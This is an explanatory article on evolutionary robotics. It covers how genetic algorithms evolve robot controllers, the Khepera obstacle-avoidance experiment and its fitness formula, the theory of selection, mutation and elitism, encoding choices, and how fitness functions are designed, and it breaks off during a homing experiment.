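# Genetic algorithms for robot controllers: selection, mutation and the limits set by fitness evaluation

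## How a genetic algorithm breeds a robot controller

A genetic algorithm is a computer search method modelled on natural selection. It tests a population of candidate solutions, copies the better ones more often than the worse ones, makes random changes to the copies, and tests again. In robotics, the candidates are usually controllers, the programs or neural networks that turn a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. Researchers call this work evolutionary robotics. Some also evolve the robot's body, but Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, describe control as the typical application.

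### The loop

The algorithm copies and changes genomes, each of which is a list of numbers or symbols that encodes one controller. If the controller is a neural network with a fixed layout, the genome can simply list the strength of every connection, always in the same order.

1. The program fills the first population with random genomes.
2. It decodes each genome into a controller, lets that controller drive a real or simulated robot for a fixed time, and computes a score from what the robot did. One such test is an evaluation. The rule that produces the score is the fitness function.
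3. It gives higher-scoring genomes more copies in the next population. This is selection, and the worst genomes often get no copies at all.
4. It pairs up some of the copies and exchanges parts between them, which is crossover. Cut two genomes of six numbers after the second number, for example, and one offspring gets the first parent's opening two numbers and the second parent's last four.
5. It alters some entries at random, which is mutation.
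6. The new population replaces the old one, and the program goes back to step 2.

Steps 2 to 6 make up one generation. The first population behaves more or less at random, and most of its members score badly. This is fine as long as some score slightly better than others. The program stops after a set number of evaluations or once a score passes a threshold.

The process doesn't require anyone to understand the controller. The algorithm receives a single number per genome, and that number doesn't show which connections helped or hurt performance.

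The method has changed little. In *Why Evolve When You Can Adapt?* (2025), the genome is still a list of network weights, and a population of 50 evolves for 30 generations. The six best genomes pass unaltered into the next generation, a practice called elitism. Other groups apply the algorithm to a different part of the problem. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve robot bodies built from small blocks, while reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) finds a controller for each body. Each body's fitness is its trained controller's performance.

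### Why robot designers wanted it

Writing the rule that links a small mobile robot's sensors to its motors is much harder than stating what the robot should do, which is to keep moving without hitting the walls. A robot with eight distance sensors that can each return only ten different readings would have a hundred million possible combinations. Each combination needs a motor response, and every response changes what the sensors will read a moment later.

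Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992), in *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, used this difficulty to argue for evolution. Engineers had traditionally split a controller into perception, planning and action and worked on each separately. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had instead proposed splitting it into simple behaviours, such as avoiding or wandering, each linking sensors to motors, with new layers added on top of old ones. Harvey and colleagues thought both approaches would run into the same problem. The parts interact, through the controller and through the world, and the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts. (Five modules have ten possible pairwise interactions, and ten modules have 45.) A designer trying to foresee them all faces an intractable planning problem, or must rely on a creative insight that nobody can turn into a method.

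They argued that evolution gets around this if someone can write down an objective fitness function. The designer scores how well the robot does the task without assuming how it should do it. They pointed to natural evolution as proof that such a process can work "given appropriate resources", which is a large proviso. Their argument gives good reasons to expect hand design to get harder as robots grow more complex, but weaker reasons to expect evolution to get harder more slowly.

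Genetic algorithms also had a more practical attraction. The usual way to train a neural network in the early 1990s was to show it the correct output for each input, but nobody knows the correct wheel speeds at each instant for a robot in a maze. Mondada and Floreano pointed out in *Evolution of neural control structures* that a genetic algorithm needs only a specification of the behaviour wanted over the robot's whole trial.

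### From bit strings to robots

Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, credit Alan Turing with first proposing that machines could be evolved. In the 1950s he suggested that machines able to adapt and learn would be too difficult for a person to design, but that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them.

Early attempts went badly, which John Holland's *Genetic Algorithms* attributes to their reliance on mutation alone. Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, was convinced that mating was a critical part of evolution, and by the mid-1960s he had a technique that combined it with mutation. His genomes were strings of 0s and 1s. Crossover produced most of the improvement by combining useful pieces from different parents, while mutation flipped roughly one symbol in 10,000, mainly to guard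 against every string becoming the same. Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* set out the mathematics. *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his work, says researchers still dispute how far his principles govern such systems. The robot experiments below used crossover and mutation in quite different proportions from his.

Holland also identified the problem of choosing an encoding, which anyone evolving controllers has to solve. Randomly changing a few characters in a program written in an ordinary programming language usually produces a program that no longer runs. Neural networks mostly avoid this problem because any list of connection strengths is a working network. A small change in the strengths also usually makes a small change in behaviour, so the search can improve a controller gradually. Neural networks also accept raw sensor readings and produce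 low-level motor commands, and a large enough network can approximate practically any rule connecting the two. For reasons like these, the 2015 review *Evolutionary robotics* calls them the preeminent type of controller in the field.

The first robot experiments took place at about the same time. Silva and colleagues recount that in one of them, Lewis and colleagues (1992) evolved neural networks for a real six-legged robot at the University of Southern California. A workstation generated the controllers and loaded them into the robot one by one, and a person watched each attempt and scored it.

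At the University of Sussex, Harvey and colleagues began in simulation, with a model of a real two-wheeled robot that had whiskers and bumpers for sensors. Each genome encoded the layout of the controller's network, including the number of internal units, so genomes could grow longer over the generations. They ran a population of 40 for 50 generations and scored each controller on how far the robot travelled from its starting point. This produced a controller that drove straight at full speed in open space and turned when the robot touched something. Robots in earlier generations had spent most of their time colliding with things or sitting still.

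The third group worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where Francesco Mondada had helped build a miniature robot called Khepera. With Dario Floreano, then in Trieste, Mondada ran the experiment that later researchers have treated as the standard example. A fourth group, at the Italian National Research Council, started in simulation and continued on the real robot when performance dropped after the transfer.

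### The Khepera experiment

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, set out to run every step of testing on a physical robot, with no simulator and no human scorer. A population of untrained controllers spends days driving into walls, and most robots of the time would not have lasted, because a large machine with delicate sensors breaks down or gets stuck in a corner. Their robot, Khepera, is a disc 55 mm across and 30 mm high that weighs 70 g and has two wheels, each with its own motor. It kept working for weeks, even though it spent most of that time crashing.

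Eight infrared sensors around the robot's rim, six on one side and two on the other, respond to objects up to about 4 or 5 cm away. The experimenters put the robot in a looping corridor with polystyrene walls. The corridor measured about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and was only 8 to 12 cm wide. A light overhead cable connected the robot to a workstation a few rooms away, which ran the genetic algorithm and computed the network's outputs. The robot's own processor handled the sensors and motors.

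The controller was a small neural network with eight input units, one per sensor, connected to two output units, one per wheel. Each output unit multiplied each of its inputs by a connection strength (a "weight"), added the results to a constant called the threshold, and converted the sum s to a value between 0 and 1 with the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An output of 0.5 stopped the wheel, 0 drove it at full speed in one direction, and 1 drove it at full speed in the other. The output units also received the output layer's signals from the previous step through recurrent connections, which gave the network a small amount of memory.

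Floreano and Mondada's later paper, *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, gives the genome's length as 20 numbers. Sixteen must be the sensor-to-motor weights and two the thresholds, which leaves two for the recurrent connections.

The 1994 paper's appendix lists the settings. The population held 80 genomes and the run lasted 100 generations. Starting weights were random numbers between −0.5 and +0.5. Each controller drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds, or 24 seconds in total. The wheels then turned at random speeds for five seconds so that the next controller would not start where the previous one had stopped. Each generation therefore took about 39 minutes.

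The program selected genomes with a "roulette wheel", which copied them at random so that each genome's expected number of copies was proportional to its rescaled fitness. It then paired the copies at random and performed crossover on each pair with probability 0.1. Finally, it mutated each number in each genome with probability 0.2 by adding a random amount between −0.5 and +0.5.

These proportions are nearly the reverse of Holland's. Only one pair in ten underwent crossover, while mutation changed an average of four of the 20 numbers in each offspring, by amounts as large as the whole starting range on either side of zero. Only about one offspring in 87 would have had no mutations. Since the new population completely replaced the old one, even the best controller of a generation had little chance of surviving unchanged.

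### The fitness formula

At every action the workstation computed

Φ = V (1 − √Δv) (1 − i)

and the controller's fitness was the average of Φ over its 80 actions. All three variables run from 0 to 1.

V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels, regardless of direction. It rewards movement.

Δv is the difference between the two wheel speeds, taking direction into account. It is 0 when the wheels turn together and 1 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions, so the factor (1 − √Δv) rewards going straight.

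The last variable, i, is the reading of the most active proximity sensor at that moment. It approaches 1 as the robot nears a wall, so (1 − i) rewards staying away from walls.

The robot could measure all of these itself. It could not determine its position in the corridor, and *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, which reuses the task as a benchmark, gives this as the reason the score uses only wheel encoders and infrared sensors.

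The table shows how the formula scores some behaviours. It assumes an illustrative value of i = 0.2 for a robot at a reasonable distance from the walls. The value is above zero because the corridor was so narrow that some sensor was slightly active most of the time.

| Behaviour | V | Δv | i | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spins on the spot at full speed | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Spins on the spot at 44% of full speed | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
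| Drives at a wall at full speed, still some way off | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.80 |
| The same robot, pressed against the wall | any | any | 1 | 0 |
| Cruises straight at 60% of full speed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 |

The fast spinner scores zero, however far it is from the walls. A slower spinner scores at most about 0.12 here, at a speed close to 44%. The robot that charges the wall has the highest score in the table, but only briefly. At Khepera's top speed of 80 mm per second it covers 24 mm per action, so with 10 cm of clear space ahead it hits the wall during its fifth action. If it stays there, it scores zero for the remaining 75 actions, and its average over the whole trial cannot exceed 5/80, or about 0.06. The steady cruiser continues to score 0.48 per action, so its average is much higher.

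Multiplying the terms matters as much as choosing them. If the experimenters had added them, a robot standing still in open space would have earned nearly two thirds of the maximum fitness for not turning and for staying clear of obstacles.

Mondada and Floreano report that they began with V(1 − i), which seemed to them the best description of what they wanted. The robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the widest open space in the environment. They scored highly because their wheels turned fast and they stayed off the walls, even though they went nowhere. The middle factor, which penalises curved paths, went through several versions before they chose the square root, which heavily penalises even gentle curves. With one wheel at full speed and the other at 80%, V is 0.9 and Δv is 0.1. Compared with driving straight at full speed, that curve lowers the score by 10% under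 the first formula, 19% with a plain (1 − Δv) and 38% with the square root.

### What evolved

In the first generations the best controllers crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second, and most of the others rotated on the spot. Whether a creeping robot hit anything depended largely on where it started. The small starting weights probably explain some of the slowness, since a threshold of 0.5 with no other input gives an output of 0.62, which is only a quarter of full speed.

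By about the 50th generation the best controllers were close to optimal. They drove smoothly, did not touch the walls, and completed whole laps of the corridor without turning back. Over the next 50 generations only their speed increased. Floreano and Mondada averaged their fitness curves over three runs and describe the result as highly reliable. They also tested some of the best late controllers in new surroundings, with objects of different shapes, colours and textures and with light up to full sunlight. They then moved the controllers to other Khepera robots whose sensors responded slightly differently. The controllers still avoided all obstacles, so their behaviour was not specific to one corridor.

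In all three runs, the population came to drive with the six-sensor side leading, although nothing in the fitness formula, Φ, favours that direction. Khepera's body is round, its wheels run equally well both ways, and Φ has two equal maxima, one for each direction of travel. Controllers that drove the other way had only two sensors facing the way they were going, so they got stuck in sharp corners or failed to detect a wall they were scraping along, and they soon disappeared from the population. The rear sensors stayed in use, and the best late controllers changed course when something approached from behind.

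The second is a speed limit. V always rewards more speed, but the best robots never went above 48 mm per second, even after 200 generations. The sensors and motors updated only every 300 milliseconds, so at full speed the robot would have travelled 24 mm between readings. In the narrowest stretches of corridor, a 55 mm robot has just 25 mm of free width. Floreano and Keller report that when experimenters tested this explanation by raising the speed of evolved robots, the collision rate went up. The speed limit therefore came from the (1 − i) term, given the sensors' refresh rate and the width of the corridor, and no one had to work it out beforehand.

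To compare the evolved controller with a human design, the experimenters programmed Khepera with a second controller, based on one of the imaginary vehicles of the neurophysiologist Valentino Braitenberg. Each sensor speeds up the wheel on its own side and slows the other wheel, so an obstacle on the left makes the robot turn right. This works very well until two sensors on opposite sides give equal readings, as happens in a tight corner. The signals then cancel, both motors receive almost no power, and the robot stops.

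The evolved network's connections from sensors to wheels followed a similar pattern to the Braitenberg vehicle's, but it never got trapped in these tests. Its recurrent connections made the wheel speeds depend on what the robot had just been doing as well as on the current readings, so two equal readings did not necessarily stop the robot. Floreano and Mondada conclude that their controllers are more efficient than comparable man-made ones. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a comparison with one deliberately simple controller that had no memory. An engineer who had watched the Braitenberg vehicle stall could have added some memory by hand. The experimenters had built the recurrent connections into the evolved network's fixed layout, and the genetic algorithm found connection strengths that made use of them.

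## What selection and mutation can do in one generation

The genetic algorithm that found those connection strengths changes its population in two very different ways. Mutation creates genomes that did not exist before, and it creates them without regard to whether they will drive a robot better or worse. Selection uses the scores but creates nothing. It only changes how many copies each existing genome has. (Crossover sits in between, since it makes new combinations from numbers the population already contains.)

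Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, treat this split as a design rule. The operators that produce variants should use no fitness information, so a mutation should have no preferred direction. For a list of connection strengths, that usually means adding random amounts that average zero. Selection, however strict, cannot raise the best score in a generation unless a mutant beats the best parent. A good mutant is worth little unless selection copies it before chance or further mutation eliminates it.

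### Handing out copies

The Khepera experiment used a roulette wheel, a form of fitness-proportional selection. A genome's expected number of copies is its score divided by the population's average score. This works well only when scores are spread out. If scores run from 0.46 to 0.48 with an average of 0.47, the best genome gets an expected 1.02 copies. Rescaling the scores first, as Floreano and Mondada did, can restore some of the better genomes' advantage.

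Tournament selection avoids the problem by ignoring how much scores differ. The program draws k genomes at random, copies the one with the highest score, and repeats this until the next population is full. With k = 2, the best genome gets two copies on average, a middling one gets one, and the worst gets practically none. Harvey (1992), in *Evolutionary Robotics and SAGA*, recommended tournaments for robots partly because someone only has to decide which of two robots did better. The program can also hold tournaments on separate computers without collecting all the scores in one place.

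In truncation selection, which animal breeders also use, the program breeds the next population from a fixed number of the best genomes and discards the rest. If it keeps 20 out of 100, each survivor gets five copies on average.

Any of these schemes can include elitism. Beyer and Schwefel distinguish "plus" selection, which is elitist and makes parents compete with their offspring for places in the next generation, from "comma" selection, where the program discards all parents even if they outscored all their offspring.

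### Takeover and premature convergence

A standard way to compare selection schemes is to measure takeover time. With mutation and crossover switched off, this is the number of generations it takes for copies of the best genome to fill the population, starting from a single copy. Goldberg and Deb calculated it for several schemes in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*.

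The calculation for tournaments is short. An inferior genome can win only if all k contestants are inferior. So if a fraction Q of the population is inferior now, the expected fraction in the next generation is Q^k, and after t generations it is Q raised to the power k^t. With N genomes, Q starts at 1 − 1/N. Setting the final value to 1/N, which means that one inferior genome is left, and solving for t gives approximately

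t = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln k

For N = 100 and k = 2, this is 8.8 generations. The table compares this with other settings at the same population size. The roulette-wheel row uses Goldberg and Deb's formula for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Scheme | Expected copies of the best genome in the first generation | Takeover time in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Roulette wheel, evenly spread scores | 2 | about 460 |
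| Tournaments of 2 | 2 | about 9 |
| Tournaments of 5 | 5 | about 4 |
| Truncation, best 20 of 100 | 5 | 3 |

The methods in the top two rows start at the same pace. Roulette-wheel selection then slows down because the poor genomes disappear early, which raises the average score and leaves the best genome competing with others that score almost as well. Tournament selection doesn't slow down for this reason, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

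These figures are averages, and actual results vary by chance. If the program draws contestants at random with replacement, the best of 100 genomes has about a one in seven chance (0.99 to the power 200) of never entering a two-way tournament in a given generation, and so leaving no copies. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, call this kind of randomness selection noise, or genetic drift, and say it directly affects how well a genetic algorithm performs.

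Fast takeover can spread bad genes along with good ones, because the best genome in an early generation is rarely good in every part. Suppose one controller wins because its weights steer it away from walls, although one of its thresholds makes it move slowly. Selection copies the whole genome, including the threshold. Nine generations later every robot moves slowly, and the better threshold that a losing competitor carried is gone. This is called premature convergence. Goldberg and Deb describe how genes with a small effect on the score settle on the wrong value through chance associations with genes that have a large effect.

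Crossover could have combined the good steering with the good threshold, but only while both were still in the population. After takeover it mostly exchanges identical pieces, and whatever was lost can return only through mutation. This takes a reasonable time for a single gene, but the time grows exponentially with the number of genes that have to change together. Weaker selection, larger populations and several partly separate populations all delay the problem, though Goldberg and Deb don't think that larger or separate populations are a general solution.

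Harvey was much less worried about convergence. He expected robot controllers to grow gradually from simple ones, with genomes getting longer, and argued that such a population would always be a cluster of near relatives. On this view convergence is normal, and the useful question is how far mutation can spread the cluster without losing the best genome. This fits how people run these experiments. In *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) evolved controllers for object-carrying robots with a population of 100 and tournaments of two for 100 generations, or about eleven takeover times. They used no crossover, so every new weight after the first population came from mutation.

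### Step size

How much mutation can contribute depends first on how much it changes the controller. A tiny change is about as likely to help as to hurt, because a smooth fitness function is nearly linear over a short enough distance, so half of all directions increase fitness. But any improvement from such a change is small. A large change could improve fitness a lot, though it almost never does.

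Theorists usually make this precise with a test function called the sphere, on which fitness depends only on the distance R between the current parameters and the best ones. Suppose a mutation adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to each of n parameters. The mutant typically moves about σ along the line to the optimum, either towards it or away from it. It also moves sideways in the other n − 1 directions, which by Pythagoras increases its distance from the optimum by about nσ²/(2R) in total. A mutant is better than its parent only if it moves towards the optimum by more than this.

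If s = nσ/R is the step size relative to the distance left, the chance of improvement for large n is

P = 1 − Φ(s/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The chance starts near one half for very small steps and falls as s grows. Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers (2018), in *Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces*, proved that it falls steadily for any number of parameters.

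The average progress follows from the same geometry. If the algorithm keeps the parent whenever the mutant is worse, a failed mutation costs an evaluation but loses no ground. The expected fraction of the remaining distance that one evaluation covers is then

(1/n) × [s φ(s/2) − (s²/2)(1 − Φ(s/2))]

where φ is the standard normal density. *The Quantum Sphere* (2026) gives the best value as s = 1.224, where 27% of mutants are improvements and the bracket equals 0.2025. For 100 parameters the two formulas give the following.

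| Relative step size s | Chance that a mutant is better | Share of remaining distance covered per evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% | 0.04% |
| 1.22 | 27% | 0.20% |
| 3 | 7% | 0.09% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.01% |

Even with ideal steps, each evaluation covers about a fifth of one percent of the distance to the optimum. The classical result is that this fraction scales as 1/n, where n is the number of parameters. Ingo Rechenberg, one of the Berlin students who founded this line of work in the 1960s, derived it approximately in his 1971 dissertation, and Akimoto and colleagues later proved upper and lower bounds with the same dependence on n. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the loss from sideways movement at a given σ, so the best σ is half as large, and so is the typical gain. Halving the distance to the optimum takes about 3.4 evaluations per parameter, or roughly 70 for a genome of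 20 numbers, like Khepera's, and 34,000 for one of 10,000.

The sphere is easy for evolution in that it has no plateaus, cliffs or false peaks, but hard in that every parameter matters equally. Mutating a parameter that has no effect on the score does no harm, so the n in the formula should count only the parameters that matter. This is one reason the formula doesn't rule out evolving large networks, and researchers have since used evolution strategies on networks with billions of parameters.

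An evolution strategy of that kind moves one parameter vector toward the average of its better-scoring random variants. The selected variants tend to share a component toward the optimum, while their sideways movements point in unrelated directions and partly cancel when averaged. Beyer and Schwefel report that averaging μ selected variants can shrink the sideways part by a factor of up to √μ, which allows larger steps.

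A step size that suits the beginning of a run is too large later, because s grows as R shrinks. Beyer and Schwefel show this with ten parameters, each starting 10 units from its best value, and a fixed σ of 1. At the start, about 44% of mutants are improvements. Once the search is within 2 units of the optimum, roughly one mutant in 80 is an improvement, and progress nearly stops.

Rechenberg's remedy was to adjust the step size according to the success rate. If more than a fifth of mutants are improvements, the steps are too small and should grow; if fewer are, they should shrink. In the version that Akimoto and colleagues analyse, each success multiplies σ by some factor and each failure divides it by the fourth root of that factor, so σ holds steady at one success in five. On the sphere, that success rate gives only about 7% less than the best possible progress. The Khepera experiment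 had no such adjustment, and Leopardi and colleagues also kept the standard deviation fixed, at 0.2.

### The error threshold

Mutation also damages the good genomes that selection favors. If each of L genes mutates with probability u, a copy is unchanged with probability (1 − u)^L, which is 13% for u = 0.02 and L = 100. Two-way tournaments give the best genome two copies on average, of which about 0.27 are exact, so without elitism it will usually be lost after one generation.

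In general, a genome with c expected copies can maintain its numbers only if c(1 − u)^L is at least 1, so u can be at most about ln(c)/L. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster derived this limit, called the error threshold, for self-copying molecules, and Harvey applied it to evolving robots. The limit is about 0.7 mutations per genome with two copies and about 3 with 20 copies. Stronger selection therefore allows only a little more mutation. Longer genomes need a lower rate per gene, and Harvey complained that people routinely picked rates such as 0.01 or 0.001 without regard to genome length.

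In *Error Thresholds in Genetic Algorithms*, Ochoa looked for the threshold in actual runs. She started with a random population at a high mutation rate and lowered the rate in small steps to zero. At each step she let the population settle for thousands of generations and recorded the most common symbol at every position. This majority pattern kept changing above the threshold and was stable below it. On an aircraft wing design problem and several packing problems, with 100 genomes and tournaments of two, the threshold was about 1.0 to 1.5 mutations per genome. That is higher than 0.7, probably because the formula assumes that every mutant is equally bad, while in these problems many were nearly as good as the original.

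A mutation rate far below the threshold is also a problem, because the population hardly explores. Harvey tested this on an artificial fitness function with two peaks. He placed the whole population on one peak and timed how long the first member took to reach the other. The wait was long at very low and very high mutation rates and shortest near the rates the theory suggests.

The Khepera runs had about four mutations per genome and no elitism. They appear to break the rule badly, yet they worked, probably because exact copies were not needed. If one connection strength moves from 0.31 to 0.33, the robot drives almost exactly as before, so selection can still favour the family even though no two members are identical.

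If mutations in 70 of the 100 genes have no noticeable effect, a copy needs only the other 30 to come through unchanged. This happens 55% of the time, so two copies give 1.09 good ones on average, which is just enough. At this mutation rate, the limit is 34 genes that matter. Ochoa found something similar in the wing problem, where a few bits were random even at low mutation rates because changing them had no effect on the wing's fitness.

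Selection can also favour genomes that tolerate mutation. *Quasi-species* theory, which grew out of Eigen and Schuster's work, predicts that selection favours the group of related genomes with the highest average replication rate, even if the fastest-replicating individual is not in it. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001) reports that experiments with self-copying computer programs confirmed this prediction. "Flattest" refers to flat regions of the fitness function, where neighbouring genomes score about the same. A robot controller with a slightly lower score may therefore outlast a better one that any small change would ruin.

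### The price of elitism

Elitism removes the threshold problem for the best genome by copying it unchanged into the next generation. Leopardi and colleagues did this with the single best genome in each generation. Their network had 21 inputs, eight internal units and two outputs, which makes at least 184 connection strengths. At their mutation rate of 2% per gene, only about one copy in 40 would otherwise have escaped mutation.

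Elitism protects the genome with the highest score, but a noisy evaluation may have given that score to the wrong robot. Harvey calculated how much error a related scheme can tolerate. In his version, a mutated copy of the tournament winner replaces the loser, so the winner stays in the population unaltered. With an average of one mutation per copy and a very large population, the best genome persists only if the better robot wins more than 73% of the time.

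The other drawback is a loss of diversity. De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) measured diversity in simulated robots in *Generational Replacement and Learning for High-Performing and Diverse Populations in Evolvable Robots*. Each robot had up to 20 modules and 30 seconds to get as far forward as possible over rough ground. Both the robots' bodies and the settings of their simple controllers evolved. Each generation of 200 robots produced 200 offspring, without crossover. In the elitist version, the best 200 of the combined 400 survived, while in the generational version the offspring replaced all the parents.

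Both versions chose parents in tournaments of 20, which is very strong selection. The formula gives a takeover time of a little over two generations. De Bruin and colleagues chose this tournament size so that good robots would still leave plenty of offspring when parents could not survive.

They also ran each version with and without learning. Learning gave an optimiser 30 trials to tune the controller to its new body. After equal numbers of trials, generational replacement kept the bodies more varied both with and without learning, but without learning it also reduced performance somewhat. After 166 generations with learning, the average best score was 12.77 with elitism and 11.81 without, a statistically significant difference. Without learning, the scores were 8.81 and 8.75, which is no real difference, but those runs had used only a thirtieth as many trials.

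De Bruin and colleagues also took the bodies from generation 166 and gave each one 500 extra trials of controller tuning. Scores rose to 11.10 in the elitist runs but only to 9.67 in the generational runs. This suggests that the elitist populations contained better bodies than their scores without learning had shown.

Changing which robots survived altered both the best result and the variety left in the population, while the task and the mutation operator stayed the same. Elitism was the better choice in this experiment for producing one good robot. The value of the extra diversity is harder to judge, because de Bruin and colleagues did not test whether the more varied populations did better on a new task. They do point to smaller differences between repeated runs.

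### Encoding

So far a "small mutation" has meant a small change to the genome, but selection acts on what the robot does. The encoding determines how a change in the genome affects the robot's behavior. Beyer and Schwefel state the usual requirement that small genetic changes should, on average, cause small changes in fitness. A closely related property is locality, the tendency of similar genomes to produce similar controllers.

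Harvey and colleagues used this idea in 1992 to argue against evolving robot programs written in a high-level language. Each symbol in such a language stands for a large piece of behaviour, so replacing one changes the behaviour a lot, and the fitness function becomes coarse, with steep drops. They preferred to evolve the lowest-level parts, such as the units and links of a neural network. Their simulations showed that this could work, but they did not compare it with evolving high-level programs.

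*The Cost of Becoming* (Saad Saoud, 2026) compares ways of encoding a controller in a genome. In the direct encoding, each of the genome's 34 numbers set one of 34 controller parameters. In the developmental encoding, the same 34 numbers set the starting state of a small simulated growth process, whose parts repeatedly influenced their neighbours before the program fixed the result as a controller. (A third encoding transformed the genome in a single step and had the lowest median score.) Everything else was the same, including the starting genomes, the mutation and crossover operators and the 5,760 evaluations per run. The table shows medians over 30 runs of each.

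| Measure | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Small mutations that leave a viable controller | 91% | 65% |
| Correlation between genetic distance and controller distance | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Crossover offspring's fitness minus the parents' average | −0.16 | −0.77 |
| Viable crossover offspring | 99.7% | 76% |
| Diversity of controllers in the final population | 2.03 | 3.08 |
| Best final fitness | 1.61 | 1.48 |

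Growth amplified small genetic differences, which gave the population a wider range of controllers but also made more of the mutants fail. Crossover was affected most, because half of one parent's starting state combined with half of another's could grow into a controller unlike either parent. In terms of the previous calculations, the developmental encoding made mutations less likely to be harmless, so more of the copies produced by selection went to replacing losses.

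The difference in best final fitness was too inconsistent across runs to show that direct encoding was better. A wider range of variants and more reliable inheritance may have roughly offset each other on this task. The result covers only one growth process and one simulated walking problem, and a growth process designed for higher locality might do better. Growth had a clear advantage in recovering from early damage. When Saad Saoud wiped part of a developing controller early on, the remaining steps almost completely made up for the damage, whereas the same damage near the end lowered the median controller's fitness by 1.39 points.

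## Choosing what to reward

Selection keeps the controllers that score highly on the fitness function, so the result depends heavily on how the designer writes that function. In *Fitness functions in evolutionary robotics*, Nelson, Barlow and Doitsidis (2008) sorted about fifteen years of experiments, most of them on real robots, into seven classes according to how much of the solution the designer had built into the scoring.

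| Class | What the designer supplies | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The correct motor output for each example of sensor input | Very high |
| Behavioural | Terms for particular movements or reactions | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of fitness functions, from easy to hard | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | A measure of full or partial success, often with some behavioural terms | Moderate |
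| Environmental incremental | A series of environments, from easy to hard | Moderate |
| Competitive | A contest between evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
| Aggregate | A measure of task completion and nothing else | Very low |

Behavioural and tailored fitness functions were by far the largest group. Designers mostly developed them by trial and error, as Mondada and Floreano did with the square root in their function.

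### From prescribed movements to results

A behavioural fitness function scores movements or reactions that the designer expects to be useful. The Khepera formula, Φ = V (1 − √Δv)(1 − i), is behavioural because its factors describe wheel speeds and sensor readings, not how far the robot got round the corridor.

Some behavioural functions go much further. In 1998 Nick Jakobi evolved a controller for an eight-legged robot with a formula that Nelson and colleagues write as

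f = B₁(v_L + v_R) + B₂(v_L − v_R) + B₃(v_R − v_L) − B₄(v_L + v_R)

where v_L and v_R are the speeds of the robot's left and right sides. Exactly one of the Bs counts at any moment. B₁ applies in open space, B₂ and B₃ when there is an object on one side or the other, and B₄ when something presses the front bumper. The robot therefore earns points for going forward, turning one way, turning the other way or reversing, depending on the situation. Nelson and colleagues' verdict is that the designer had programmed a known solution in a roundabout way. That seems a little harsh, since evolution still had to find leg movements that produced those speeds, but it is fair about the avoidance strategy, which Jakobi had settled in advance.

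An aggregate fitness function scores only whether or how far the robot completed the task. For walking, it can be as short as

F = d

where d is the distance covered. One group put a six-legged robot on a treadmill, used this formula with a population of 30, and had working gaits after 23 generations. Another group evolved gaits with a product of four terms, which counted leg strides and penalised overloaded motors, tilting and scraping the belly on the floor. That took up to 50 generations. The robots and controllers were different, so the numbers don't rank the two formulas, but they do show that a robot can learn to walk without the extra terms.

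A fitness function can reward obstacle avoidance without a separate term for it. In 2001 Hoffmann and Montealegre fitted a LEGO robot with a trailing wheel that measured the length of its path, and used that length alone as the fitness score. A robot stuck against an obstacle stops adding to its path, so controllers that avoided obstacles scored higher. After 20 generations, the best controller was slightly faster than a hand-coded one and didn't hit anything.

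Tailored functions lie in between. A typical one for reaching a target is

F = 1 − d/d₀

where d₀ is the robot's distance from the target at the start and d is its distance at the end. A robot that gets halfway scores 0.5. This looks neutral, but it assumes that being closer is always better, which is false if there is a wall in the way.

A detailed fitness function gives nearly every controller a different score, so selection can favor those that score higher. But most of what evolves is a tuned version of the designer's own plan, even if that plan is poor. A simple function leaves the method open, but it may give every controller in the first population a score of zero, leaving selection no basis for choosing among them.

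Some evidence suggests that adding detail to a fitness function can produce worse controllers. In 2000, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues evolved box-pushing controllers with four fitness functions. The simplest was the distance the box had moved minus half the final distance between box and robot. The others scored changes at every time step, or rewarded active front sensors and particular wheel speeds. All four produced usable controllers, and the simplest produced the best. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the researchers' assumptions about a good solution may not have helped, though they add that the comparison was not truly statistically significant. They also point out that researchers rarely publish failed runs, so a survey will tend to make every kind of fitness function look workable.

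### A charger that earned no points

In their 1996 homing experiment, Floreano and Mondada tested whether more complex behaviour could evolve if they changed the robot and its surroundings instead of making the fitness function more complex.

The Khepera robot ran in a dark room, in a box measuring 40 by 45 cm. A black patch of floor in one corner, with a radius of about 8 cm, represented a battery charger, and a tower of small lamps stood over it. The battery was also simulated. It lasted 50 actions, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot drove onto the patch. A trial ended when the battery ran out or after 150 actions. With a real battery, which takes half an hour to charge, the ten-day run would have taken about six years.

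The robot had eight proximity sensors, two light sensors, a sensor under its body that distinguished black floor from grey, and a reading of its battery level. These twelve inputs fed five internal units with recurrent connections, which drove the two wheels. Each genome had 102 numbers, and a population of 100 evolved for 240 generations.

The fitness function was

Φ = V (1 − i)

which is the formula that had produced robots driving in circles in the earlier work. The program added up Φ over the robot's life and divided the total by 150. It gave no points while the robot was on the black patch. (This hardly mattered, because the walls were so close there that Φ was nearly zero anyway.)

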